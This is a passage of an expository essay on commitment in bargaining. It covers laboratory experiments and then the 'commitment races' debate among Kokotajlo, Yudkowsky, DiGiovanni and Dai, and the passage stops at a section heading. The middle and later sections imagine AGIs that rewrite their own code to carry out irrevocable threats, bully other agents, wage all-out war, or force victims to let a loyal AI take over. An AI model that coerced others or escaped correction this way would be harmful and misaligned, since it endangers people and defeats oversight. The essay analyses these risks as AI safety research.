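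No responder wrote such a contract. Most paid the delegate more for larger shares, which gave him some reason to hold out but still let him accept less. When proposers could see the contract, this raised the responders' average share from 39 to 49 per cent of the money, while the proposers' share fell from 49 to 39 per cent. Failed deals destroyed about 12 per cent in both cases, so commitment here only moved money from proposers to responders.

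Fershtman and Gneezy found that hiring a delegate reduced the responder's share when proposers couldn't see the delegate's contract, because proposers expected a delegate to be more willing to accept a low offer.

Proposers also gained from hiring delegates, although this gave them no new way to commit themselves. Fershtman and Gneezy attribute the gain to responders being less willing to reject a low offer when doing so would also deprive the delegate of his pay.

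Writing a contract is closer to real commitment than typing a minimum share into a computer, but the experimenters still provided the delegate and the budget, and guaranteed that nobody could renegotiate. Outside the laboratory, a bargainer has to think of a way to bind herself and persuade the other side that it will hold. Poulsen notes that his experiment leaves out this creative step. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how often people would commit, or how well commitment would work.

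### Commitments that help the other side

People seem to readily learn to make commitments that benefit both sides. Poulsen describes an experiment by Andreoni in which sellers could offer buyers a money-back guarantee. Most sellers learned to offer one, and the guarantees made trade considerably more efficient.

Giving something away before bargaining starts can make a deal less likely. In *To Commit or not to Commit?* (Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann, 2014), pairs of players negotiated over a shared project. Each could make a contribution that was worth 10 to the other player and cost the contributor between 1 and 9. Only the contributor knew the exact cost. One player, say Ann, proposed a payment to or from the other, Ben, and if he accepted, both contributed. In half the sessions, the experimenters committed Ann to contributing before the talks began.

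In the version closest to the theory, Ben accepted 72 per cent of proposals when Ann was free and 36 per cent when she was already committed. When she is free, she can offer her contribution in exchange for his, but once she has committed it, she has to pay him to contribute. She then has less to gain from a deal, so she risks losing the deal by offering him too little.

The difference was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when players could decide whether to contribute after a rejection. It became significant again when they could also chat for three minutes beforehand, though chatting made agreement more common overall. Hoffmann and colleagues connect this to climate talks, in which the European Union has seen early commitments to prevent environmental damage as a good example for others. The experimenters imposed the commitment, so the results can't show how Ben would respond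 if Ann had chosen to go first.

### Bargaining with people who might never give in

In these experiments, a failed deal ended the round. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) instead tested Abreu and Gul's theory, in which bargainers can hold out. In their experiment, also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, they introduced obstinate types, who never moved from a fixed demand, and observed how the ordinary participants behaved.

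As the theory predicts, some participants imitated the obstinate types to build a reputation as hard bargainers. Others opened with demands low enough to satisfy an obstinate opponent. But aggressive demands were more common, and conflicts lasted longer, than the theory predicts. Participants apparently found the even split less attractive when they could profit from seeming unable to accept it.

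The experiment by Embrey and colleagues is the clearest laboratory support for Schelling's claim that bargainers benefit from seeming obstinate, and for the view that the resulting contest is wasteful. They caution that the theory is most useful where the source of stubborn behaviour is well established, as it was in their experiment because they introduced the stubborn bargainers themselves.

How far people imitate stubbornness may also depend on what they know about each other. In *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*, Malik, Mihm and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found that men were more likely than women to imitate obstinate types when players didn't know each other's gender, but not when they did. Pairs of men also took longer to agree than other pairs.

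## The race to commit before thinking

The participants in these experiments knew the rules and payoffs before they committed. Outside the laboratory, bargainers also have to decide how much to find out before committing. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that the advantage of committing first pushes agents to bind themselves before they understand their situation, and that this can end in disaster for everyone. He was mainly worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, because it might be able to rewrite its own code. He described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", but a year later added that he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

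### Agents that threaten and give in

The agents in Kokotajlo's argument, which he calls consequentialists, choose their actions entirely by the expected consequences. Game theorists call such agents best responders. They don't care how their options came about, so if Ben deliberately puts one in a bad position, it responds just as it would to bad luck.

Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they would lose too much by getting a reputation for it. Many people don't behave this way. In Poulsen and Tan's experiment, for example, some proposers refused to hand over most of the money.

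Among best responders, the first to commit therefore has great power over the rest. Schelling advised that a potential victim has to bind himself before the threat is made, so even an agent that only wants to defend itself has a reason to hurry.

### Moving first without acting first

Schelling's bargainers usually commit and then make sure the other side finds out. Kokotajlo points out that chronological order doesn't matter. Suppose Ann and Ben each submit a sealed demand for a share of 10, Ben on Monday and Ann on Friday. If neither knows anything about the other's demand, Ben gains nothing by being early. But suppose he knows Ann well enough to work out on Monday that she will demand 7 on Friday, whatever he does. His best response is to demand 3, so he does. Ann has in effect moved first, although she acted four days later.

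*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski 2018) calls this kind of order logical time. In its example, a chess player considers moving her bishop, plays out the rest of the game in her head, sees that she would lose, and decides against the move. The game she actually plays depends on the imagined one, so it comes later in logical time. Similarly, an agent that tries to predict someone's choice is trying to come after that choice in logical time. Forecasters normally want to do this, but Demski notes that it can be better to come earlier in Chicken.

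Demski offers logical time as an aid to intuition, not a formal theory, and says that Scott Garrabrant mentioned the idea in an earlier post. In logical time, an agent's past is whatever has influenced its decision, and its future is whatever its decision influences. Many things are in neither. If Ann and Ben each commit without knowing anything about the other, neither commitment is in the other's past, even if they make them years apart. They are therefore in the same logical position as the players in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, who attempt their commitments simultaneously.

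### How knowledge becomes a liability

If Ann works out Ben's commitment before making her own, she has in effect moved second. Suppose Ben has committed to demanding 9 out of 10. Finding this out helps Ann, because she can ask for 1 instead of asking for more and getting nothing. But it hurts her that Ben knew she would find out, because that made it safe for him to demand 9. If he had thought she couldn't predict him, he would have had to worry that she would ask for 5 and they would both get nothing.

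This can give an advantage to the agent that is worse at thinking. Suppose Ann has enough computing power to simulate Ben fully, but he can't simulate her. Ben can then treat her decision as a response to his, while she has to take his as given. Kokotajlo traces discussion of the problem to at least 2009, and credits Garrabrant, Wei Dai and Demski with describing how it arises among agents that reason about each other's reasoning.

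It seems odd that extra computing power could hurt Ann, since she could always use less of it. But thinking less only helps her if Ben knows that she has done so, just as refusing to look only helped Poulsen's second players when the first player knew. And if Ben reasons as Ann does, he will also decide to think less, and neither will gain an advantage over the other. An agent that simply lacks computing power doesn't have to prove any restraint, as long as others know about its weakness. (Updateless agents are meant to avoid this trap by following the policy that looked best before they learned anything.)

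Simple-mindedness also has disadvantages. A program that always demands 9 gets 9 from any best responder that can read it, but it gets nothing if it meets a copy of itself or if the pie turns out to be worth only 8.

In many games it is better to know more. A player of rock-paper-scissors wants to predict her opponent's move. A buyer and a seller who are both unsure of the market price may each want the other to name a figure first. Being predictable helps an agent only if the other side's best response is one the agent likes, as in Chicken.

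Ben could make the same kind of counter-commitment by refusing to predict Ann. In Chicken, that would be like wearing a blindfold, which leaves her no reason to throw out her steering wheel. But Ben would still want to avoid a crash, so he might install a sensor that beeps if her car hasn't swerved. Once Ann knows about the sensor, throwing out her wheel makes sense again. The drivers are then competing over who is more willing to go without information.

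Ranking agents by computing power doesn't settle who moves first. The order can be unclear because two agents may predict each other. Demski observes that standard game theory in effect places each player after the other, since in a Nash equilibrium each player's choice is a best response to the other's. He leaves open whether that makes sense in logical time. A quick reasoner may also roughly predict a slower, more powerful one by studying similar agents in similar situations, although it will sometimes be wrong.

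Agents can also learn from simpler versions of their game, including the same game played by agents who have had less time to think. Demski concludes that even a single encounter resembles a repeated game, which can support bullying as well as cooperation. In a reply to a reader, he notes that a learning method for Chicken could settle on always going straight after checking that this teaches the other player to swerve.

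### Why everyone commits too soon

Suppose Ann and Ben can each either think for a while or immediately bind themselves to some rough rule that favours them. If both think, they split 10 equally. If only one of them thinks, that one discovers the other's rule and accepts 3, leaving 7. If both commit immediately, neither knows what the other has done. Assume that their rules are incompatible one time in five, which leaves both with nothing, and that otherwise the rules cancel out and they get 5 each. Each then expects 4. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

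| | Ben commits now | Ben thinks first |
|---|---|---|
| Ann commits now | 4, 4 | 7, 3 |
| Ann thinks first | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

Ann does better by committing now whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. So both commit and get 4 each, when they could have had 5 each if both had waited.

If hasty rules clashed more than two times in five, the game would become a version of Chicken, and Ann would prefer to think first if she were sure that Ben would commit without thinking. But she would need to think to estimate how often the rules clash, so the agents who commit earliest are least able to tell how dangerous committing is.

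Kokotajlo argues that an advanced AI would not necessarily foresee the danger and choose a better commitment. He agrees that agents will weigh the benefits of learning more against those of committing early, but he expects the rivalry to make them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best, when they may still lack some of the understanding that people have. Even if they are already wiser than people, they could make mistakes that nobody has anticipated.

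He compares their situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop the game or let a pot grow. Suppose Ann goes first, the pot starts at 10, and it doubles each time a player lets it grow. Whoever stops the game gets 80 per cent, and Ben has to stop when the pot reaches 80. If Ann stops immediately, she gets 8 and he gets 2. If they both wait until the end, she gets 16 and he gets 64. But Ann would rather stop one turn earlier, when the pot is 40, and take 32. Ben can foresee this, which would leave him with 8, so he would rather stop at 20 and take 16. Ann can foresee that too, which would leave her with 4, so she stops at the start and takes 8. Agents in a commitment race give up understanding much as Ann and Ben give up the larger pot.

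Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is strongest in acausal bargaining, where agents that may never communicate or affect each other still base their decisions on what they can work out about each other. In his view, many others may be observing such an agent's thoughts and acting on them, so it can't bluff, and thinking before it commits may give something away.

### When two standards of fairness collide

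A race can end badly even if nobody is trying to exploit anyone. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that think for a while about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies heavily. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

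The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. A side's maximum gain is what it would gain from the deal that is best for it, among those that leave the other side no worse off than with no deal.

The two standards often agree, but not always. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 10 tonnes of grain, and Ben can store only 5, so any more is worthless to him. If each usable tonne is worth 1, their payoffs *u*₁ and *u*₂ must satisfy *u*₁ + *u*₂ ≤ 10 and *u*₂ ≤ 5. Both get 0 if there is no deal.

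Nash's rule gives them 5 each, because 5 × 5 = 25 is the largest product available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides the gains in proportion to the most each person could get, which is 10 for Ann and 5 for Ben. Ann therefore gets 6.67 and Ben gets 3.33, which is two thirds of the maximum in each case.

Ann and Ben both have a reasonable argument. If Ben had unlimited storage, either rule would give them 5 each. His limited storage only rules out deals that would have given him more than 5, and neither rule would have chosen those anyway. Ben can argue from Nash's condition about shorter lists that losing those deals should make no difference. Ann can reply that the most Ben could hope for has halved, so it is fair for him to settle for less.

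| | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept the Nash solution | 5 | 5 |
| Both accept the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Each is bound to the standard that favours it | 0 | 0 |

If Ann has bound herself to punish anyone who denies her 6.67 tonnes, and Ben has bound himself to punish anyone who denies him 5, their demands add up to 11.67 tonnes. They have only 10, so they lose everything over a shortfall of 1.67 tonnes. In an all-out war, both might end up with less than 0.

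Such a clash can happen even if both sides understand the risk. Suppose each has one chance to commit to the standard that favours it, and they settle halfway between the two standards if neither commits. By the same kind of calculation as for Chicken, Ann commits with probability 1/5 and Ben with probability 1/7, so they clash about 3 per cent of the time. With very many chances to commit, the probability of a clash approaches 17 per cent. But an agent that hasn't realised that anyone could sincerely hold a different standard sees no reason to hold back. If neither has realised this, and each adopts the standard that favours it, they are certain to clash.

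### Why AI systems might be more exposed than people

Kokotajlo argues that the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing AGIs from making disastrous commitments, though he doesn't claim that they will make them by default. An AI with exactly the values its builders intended could still get into ruinous fights with systems that have other values. In that case, he writes, its builders would wish they had made something that only wanted paperclips.

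Threats, submission to threats and costly fights are rather rare among people today, which might be a reason to doubt this. Kokotajlo replies that people are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, but she couldn't commit to it. An AGI might be able to commit to something equally drastic by changing its code, for example to adopt a grim trigger, a rule that punishes a single offence forever. He also expects AGIs to find it easier to make their commitments credible.

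However, a system that can rewrite its code might later be able to rewrite it again. The change binds the system only if it also removes the ability or the wish to undo it. Other agents would have to verify that it does, and reading a complex program may not tell them how it will behave under pressure. This part of the argument therefore depends on technical abilities that Kokotajlo's post assumes rather than demonstrates.

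Kokotajlo also suggests that an AGI may have less reason than a person to avoid making threats, because other agents may find it harder to retaliate against it. Concern for its reputation might also do less to stop an AGI from giving in to threats. Giving in to a sufficiently devastating threat can be worthwhile even if it makes the AGI look weak, and the AGI may not believe that other powerful agents are around to exploit that weakness.

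His last reply is that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where there is no effective authority. He thinks AGIs should be less likely to do so than people, so matching the human record would not be good enough.

Another objection is that an AI that falls for the argument to commit now, before others do, would fall for many other silly arguments for acting immediately, and would be too foolish to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. The argument to commit now is also stronger than most sales pitches for acting immediately, because a visible early commitment does work against a best responder.

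### Reputation, institutions and raw power

Real games usually take place among people who will meet again and who have friends, laws and police. Kokotajlo accepts that reputation is usually enough to deter bullying, because the stakes are usually low. Even a consequentialist won't hand over his lunch money if that would invite much more bullying later. Kokotajlo is concerned about cases where the stakes are too high, or reputation matters too little, for reputation to be a deterrent.

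He adds that moving first can be a great advantage even in repeated games, citing the folk theorem. Roughly, players who meet repeatedly and care enough about the future can sustain almost any outcome by threatening to punish anyone who departs from it. Suppose Ann and Ben divide a new pie of 10 every week, and Ben learns that Ann is permanently bound to refuse anything below 9. If he gives in, he gets 1 a week instead of nothing. Repetition can also support an equal split, as in Pei's model. The folk theorem doesn't determine which outcome the players will reach, so an agent that commits early may be able to choose it.

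Institutions may be a better defence than reputation. Many families would pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is uncommon in countries with working governments, because the authorities suppress it. AI systems might likewise agree on norms and enforce them together. But institutions take time to build, and agents are under pressure to commit first. A new authority may be unable to release agents from commitments they have already made. Extreme inequality of power could also weaken this defence, since the strongest agents might write the rules.

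Sceptics can also argue that bargaining skill matters much less than raw power. If the worst Ann can do to Ben is reduce his payoff from 10 to 8, she can't extract more than 2 from him by threatening him. If she is far stronger, she may be able to take what she wants without bargaining. On this view, threats matter mostly between agents of similar strength, or where destroying things is much easier than creating them.

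This limits how much an agent can win by threatening others, and therefore how hard it should race to commit. If one AI system became much more powerful than all others on Earth, a commitment race there might not matter much. But the incentive to race remains among roughly equal agents, and an agent that commits early may not yet know how strong its future opponents will be.

Commitments also reduce flexibility. An agent that can't retreat ought to be more reluctant to commit than a person who can break an oath, because it will be stuck with its mistakes. And an agent that can foresee the consequences of its commitments can choose better ones, which gives it a reason to learn more first. Knowledge doesn't guarantee bargaining power, though. If Ben knows almost nothing and binds himself to fight unless he gets his way, a well-informed best responder will give in.

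The race depends on the assumption that other agents will reward a commitment made before thinking, but critics reply that a sound agent would not.

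## The case that sound agents do not reward commitments

If Ben binds himself to demanding 9 out of 10, he gains only if Ann learns of it and accepts the remaining 1. In a reply to *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a sensible agent wouldn't do this, so races arise only among agents who respond foolishly to someone who seems committed. He gave a rule for the ultimatum game under which Ben gains nothing by demanding more than a fair share, however early he commits.

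### Refusing just often enough

Suppose Ben demands *d* out of 10, and Ann thinks 5 each would be fair. She accepts any demand up to 5. If he demands more, she accepts with probability just under 5/*d* and otherwise refuses, which leaves both with nothing. Ben's expected payoff from demanding more than 5 is *d* times that probability, which is slightly less than 5.

| Ben demands | Ann accepts | Ben expects | Ann expects | Average loss |
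|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | Just under 5/6 of the time | Just under 5 | About 3.33 | About 1.67 |
| 9 | Just under 5/9 of the time | Just under 5 | About 0.56 | About 4.44 |

Ann can also set her acceptance probabilities so that the greedier Ben's demand, the lower his expected payoff. If she accepts a demand for 6 with probability 82 per cent and a demand for 9 with probability 53 per cent, Ben expects 4.92 from the first and 4.77 from the second.

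Ann doesn't consider when Ben made his demand or whether he could still withdraw it, so he gains nothing by committing before she does. She isn't retaliating either. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't look for ways to hurt someone who demanded 6 instead of 5.

A responder who refuses anything below 5 also deters greedy proposers who best respond to her policy. But if Ben demands 6 anyway, she gets nothing, while Yudkowsky's rule would give her about 3.33 on average. That is still less than the 4 she would get by giving in. The gap is largest when Ben demands about 7, where accepting would give her 3 and the rule gives her 2.14 on average.

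The responders in Güth and Kocher's review accepted offers of 4 out of 10 more often than Ann would, and offers of 1 less often. Ann would accept an offer of 1 more than half the time.

The same method works in Chicken. Suppose Ben has thrown out his steering wheel, and Ann considers it fair for both to swerve and get 3. If she swerves with probability just under 3/4, he expects slightly less than 3, and she expects about 0.75, compared with 1 if she always swerved. If a crash gives each driver −98 instead of 0, going straight slightly more than once in 102 times is enough to make his commitment unprofitable. But even at this small risk, she loses nearly all of the 1 she would expect from always swerving.

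### Honest disagreements about fairness

Ben may demand 6 because he sincerely thinks he deserves it. Ann doesn't have to find out whether he is sincere, because her rule gives him no reason to pretend. They reach a deal about five times in six and lose 1.67 of the 10 on average, whereas they would lose all 10 every time if Ann always refused. In the grain dispute over whether to use the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard, Ben would accept Ann's demand for 6.67 tonnes almost three times in four.

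An earlier version of the idea does not use randomisation. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes that an agent accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would at the fair one. Suppose two players can get 12 each by cooperating fully, or 8 each if they fail to agree. One thinks 12 each is fair, while the other thinks it fair to take 13 and leave 11. If the first player accepted 11, others would have a reason to adopt self-serving standards. But he can safely accept a deal that gives him 10 and the other player 11. Both get more than 8, and the other player still gets less than the 12 she could have had by agreeing to his standard.

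To find such a deal, each player can list acceptable outcomes, starting with the one he considers fair and making each later outcome worse for both. In Yudkowsky's example, one player's list starts with 100 each, then gives him 98 and the other player 99, then 96 and 98. The other player makes her own list in the same way, and they settle where the lists meet. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalises the idea by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

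Similar rules can limit the damage when both sides commit without seeing what the other has done. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives an example, adapted here to a pie of 10. Ann and Ben each commit to taking 5.1. Each also commits to destroying anything the other takes beyond 4.9, plus half of any shortfall in their own share below 5.1. They end up with 4.7 each, so together they lose 0.6, although their claims initially overlapped by only 0.2. The losses stay limited because each further round of punishment is half as large as the one before.

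### How harsh the rule has to be

Stuart Armstrong suggested a gentler version of the 2013 proposal, in which each side gets the share that the other side thinks it deserves. If Ann and Ben each think they deserve 6 and the other deserves 4, they get 4 each and waste only 2. But Ben's share depends entirely on Ann's standard, so he loses nothing by claiming 9 for himself.

Yudkowsky answered that penalising greed is necessary because some people can be exploited. If those who can't be exploited don't penalise greed, everyone has a reason to adopt a greedy standard in case they meet someone who gives in. When two people with greedy standards meet, they destroy a lot of value.

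The probabilistic rule has the same problem. Suppose Ben can't tell which responders always give in. The table shows what he can expect if he demands 9 from everyone, given how the remaining responders behave. He could always get 5 by asking for 5. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

| Responders who always give in | The rest accept 5 times in 9 | The rest accept half the time | The rest always refuse |
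|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 10% | 5.40 | 4.95 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 6.20 | 5.85 | 2.70 |
| 60% | 7.40 | 7.20 | 5.40 |

If one responder in ten always gives in, the rest can deter Ben from making greedy demands by refusing them at least about half the time. If three in ten give in, the rest have to refuse nearly two thirds of the time. If more than five in nine give in, the rest can't deter him even by always refusing. Responders who use the rule therefore benefit if Ben can recognise them, because he can then ask them for 5 and make greedy demands only of others.

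Ann also has to consider what Ben can do after she refuses. Yudkowsky warned in a 2013 post that a worse deal is no deterrent if the other side can get another deal elsewhere. Suppose a refusal sends Ben to a second responder who also has a pie of 10 and, like Ann, accepts demands for 9 five times in nine. With two chances, he expects 7.2 from demanding 9. Ann and the second responder would both have to refuse more often to deter him.

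### Making one's way of deciding part of the game

The rule is one case of a more general strategy of treating one's way of making decisions as a move in the game. Suppose Ann and Ben each write a program to play Chicken, and each program can read the other. If Ann's program always swerves when Ben's will go straight, his best reply is a program that goes straight and makes this obvious. Ann should instead write a program that rewards him for writing a cooperative one that hers can easily analyze.

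Ann's program could first look for a plan both sides consider fair, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If it found none, it would limit Ben's expected payoff to slightly less than he would have got from the plan Ann considers fair. Within that limit, it would do as well as possible for her.

If this works, learning about each other no longer puts Ann or Ben at a disadvantage, so neither has a reason to commit before thinking. If Ann finds out that Ben has committed to going straight, she doesn't have to swerve. Ben also benefits from studying Ann, because he can see how to get a good deal.

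Yudkowsky says he became interested in such possibilities through the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. He doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew everything relevant about each other would have to defect. He recommends being just as suspicious of the claim that whoever commits first gets 9 out of 10, especially if it implies that the agent with less computing power should win.

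Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks the comparison is misleading. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni distinguishes collective action problems, in which the players agree on a better outcome and only need a way to reach it, from bargaining problems, in which they want different outcomes. Greater ability should help with the first kind but doesn't obviously help with the second.

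Even the prisoner's dilemma becomes a bargaining problem if the players can randomise together. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. Ben could insist on a plan in which Ann always cooperates and he defects 30 per cent of the time. Ann would average 2.1, barely more than the 2 she gets from mutual defection, and Ben would average 3.6.

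### Opponents who have already committed

DiGiovanni argues that a policy of making fair demands and refusing unfair ones solves the whole problem only if practically all agents who can enter high-stakes bargaining adopt it, or if the other side chooses its own policy as a best response to it.

The second assumption fails if Ben reasons as Ann does. She won't adjust to his commitments because she doesn't want to be exploited, and he may refuse to adjust to hers for the same reason. He may then bind himself to a demand for 9 because he expects many agents to give in. By the time they meet, her refusals can't change what he did, and she gets 0.56 on average instead of the 1 she could have had. His commitment may have been a reasonable gamble when he made it, even though it turns out badly.

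Other critics of Yudkowsky make the point more abstractly. Ann refuses in order to push Ben towards her standard of fairness, but Ben could also punish her for having that standard, to push her towards his. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently capable agents wouldn't compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other. If someone tried, he would refuse every offer below 9, and they couldn't stop him. The critics answered that he would still lose what he could have gained by giving in, and asked why most superintelligent agents should share his attitude.

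The first assumption, that nearly everyone adopts the policy, requires agents to converge on it without talking to each other first. DiGiovanni thinks very capable agents will often converge on the best way to solve a problem, but that the best way to bargain depends on whom an agent expects to bargain with. Agents with different experiences or initial beliefs may learn different methods. Even if they share a decision theory, they may model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. They may also face their most important negotiations before they become very capable.

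*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* raises a related doubt about its own solution. An opponent might bind itself so early, or with so little thought, that it couldn't take Ann's way of responding into account. Refusing to yield to such a "rock" doesn't seem to deter anyone, so Ann seems to have a reason to make an exception and yield. But if many agents made this exception, committing before thinking would become advantageous again.

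A reader of that post replied that Ann's refusal is aimed at the earlier decision to become a rock, not at the rock itself. If agents yielded to rocks of unknown origin, greedy bargainers would turn themselves into rocks and hide how they had done it. Agents would then come to suspect all rocks. The post's author thought this might be right, but pointed out that it works only if Ann's refusal can somehow influence a much simpler mind that can't predict her in detail.

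The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the same difficulty in 1984. In his example, two people live on a desert island and neither can hide his dispositions from the other. One becomes someone who always carries out his threats, and enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The victim can free himself by visibly becoming someone who always ignores threats, since a new threat would then only hurt the person who made it. Parfit thought this change would be rational.

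But suppose the owner of the bomb forgets about the change and demands a coconut. The victim refuses and both die. Parfit held that the refusal was irrational, because the victim knew it would be disastrous for him and better for no one. On this view, it can be rational to become a person who refuses and still irrational to refuse. Someone who judges whole policies instead of single acts would not judge the two separately, but on both views refusal is very harmful if the other side has already committed.

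### From one game to a decision theory

Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists, even in theory. Yudkowsky described how he would act in one particular game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn that into a general decision theory, even an informal one. He suggests that the answer may instead be that agents race as cleverly as they can, or that they both race and cooperate in some messy way.

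Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution should have, which rule out some naive proposals, and didn't claim to have derived one from first principles.

Ann can calculate 5/*d* only because she knows the size of the pie, how much Ben would lose from a refusal, and what counts as fair. In a real negotiation, she may not know any of these exactly.

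Kokotajlo mostly agrees with Yudkowsky about how rational agents would behave. He had said only that races occur among consequentialists in his narrow sense, and an agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule isn't one. But under standard accounts of rationality, agents should still best-respond, so people might build an AI that does so, or an AI might pick up the idea while it is immature. He also accepts that perhaps no simple decision theory does well among many different agents who learn about each other and rewrite themselves. Many ordinary people might do better than any such theory.

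Kokotajlo therefore suggests looking beyond traditional decision theories. An agent could maximise expected utility subject to a constraint against being exploited. It would need a way to judge which actions would let others exploit it, and would avoid any that seemed likely to. A clever opponent might find a form of exploitation that the agent fails to recognise, and an overcautious agent would turn down good deals. Kokotajlo suggests that the agent could revise its understanding of exploitation over time, if it also checked its own reasoning for signs that someone was manipulating it.

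DiGiovanni replied that such a constraint isn't robust, because a greedy agent can adopt a similar constraint against making concessions. Kokotajlo distinguished being exploited from being hurt. Nobody can exploit a rock, because nobody profits from threatening it. An agent that never gives in to threats is equally safe from exploitation by threats, but an opponent that has already committed may still harm it. DiGiovanni largely agreed, adding that such an opponent isn't necessarily stupid, since its commitment may have looked profitable at the time.

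### Which opponents an agent expects to meet

Suppose every opponent Ann meets is either a best responder who can predict her or someone who has already bound himself to demand 9. If she always gives in, she gets 1 from everyone, because the best responders demand 9 too. If she follows Yudkowsky's rule, the best responders ask for 5, so she gets 5 from them and about 0.56 from the others. The rule is better for her if fewer than 90 per cent of her opponents have already committed.

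The case for refusing is weaker if refusal leads to something worse than no deal. If the committed opponents also inflict a loss of 50 on her whenever she refuses, the rule is better only when they make up less than 15 per cent of all opponents. Both percentages come from this made-up example. Kokotajlo argues, without numbers, that someone who cares only about consequences should adopt a policy of refusal only if few enough opponents will hurt her for it. Others may have further reasons to refuse, such as valuing justice for its own sake.

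Whether an agent should make a greedy commitment depends on how it expects others to respond. If it expects most to give in, it has a strong reason to commit. If it expects many to refuse, it should expect its demands mostly to start fights, and others may even join forces against it. Either expectation can be partly self-fulfilling, because agents are more likely to give in where they expect greedy commitments to be common.

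DiGiovanni notes that more kinds of agents accept fair demands than unfair ones, so fair demands are usually less risky, and that evolution tends to select for agents that prefer symmetrical standards. Kokotajlo adds that human cultures have tried many ideas of fairness, and that agents can learn from how well those ideas worked. He also doubts that most agents will start out as pure best responders. A person or an AI has usually learned some defences against exploitation from its history, and an agent that understands commitment races has a further reason not to become a best responder.

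However, an agent with unusual values may not mind conflict much, or may be very confident that others will give in. DiGiovanni expects such agents to be rare, but thinks it unwise to assume that AI systems with unfamiliar values will always consider greedy demands too risky. Even agents who all want to be fair can clash in asymmetric games, where several different outcomes may seem fair.

Dai and Kokotajlo also draw different lessons from how people respond to threats. Dai points out that people often give in to threats, including empty ones, and that governments fairly often negotiate with terrorists. AI systems that learned from people or deferred to them might be no better. Kokotajlo agrees that people are bad at resisting threats, but observes that society mostly works anyway, and expects AI systems to do better by default. Dai thinks future exploitation could be much worse than today's.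 People who exploit workers now have to keep them alive and avoid a rebellion, but a superintelligent exploiter might demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and let that AI take over.

A procedure for splitting the difference doesn't necessarily avoid these problems. DiGiovanni considers the 2013 proposal of matching lists in a case with two AI systems, Friendly and Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down without the procedure, and it doesn't much mind conflict. It also fears that Friendly will demand more once the procedure has made conflict less harmful, so it refuses to take part. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded without the procedure, which may be hard.

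DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Kokotajlo is also optimistic overall but keeps the problem among his top priorities. Both would leave much of the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable AI systems. DiGiovanni's priority is to put safeguards in place before those systems commit. These would probably be some form of safe Pareto improvement, which would leave no side worse off than it would otherwise have been.

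## Whether choosing a policy in advance removes the race

An agent that missed its chance to commit can still act as if it had committed. Suppose Ben throws out his steering wheel on Monday and Ann first hears of the game on Friday. Before she knew anything about Ben, she would have wanted to bind herself to some policy, perhaps one under which his move would leave him worse off. If she follows that policy anyway, and Ben could predict on Monday that she would, she has lost nothing by being late. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless. Some people who work on commitment races hope that updateless agents would have no reason to rush to commit.

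### Paying after losing the toss

The usual example is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks Ann for $100 and gives her nothing in return. If it lands tails, he pays her $1,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after heads.

If the coin lands heads, a best responder keeps her $100, since paying now gains her nothing. Before the toss, though, she would have wanted to bind herself to pay. That policy loses $100 half the time and wins $1,000 half the time, an average gain of $450, while refusing gains nothing. An updateless agent pays, even though nobody made her promise to. She knows the coin landed heads, but she picks the policy that looked best from her beliefs before the toss and carries out the part that applies to heads.

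In Chicken, Ben is the predictor. If he can tell that Ann would go straight even after learning that he had thrown out his steering wheel, he has a reason to keep it. Ann doesn't have to throw out her own wheel first, and she can take a year to work out which policy she would have chosen.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo was less confident that becoming updateless removes the race. He compared it to making a whole batch of commitments at once. No real agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, so it still has to decide how long to think about game theory, and about what other programs will do, before making them. When he first learned of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he now says he is glad he couldn't bind himself.

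### Two updateless drivers

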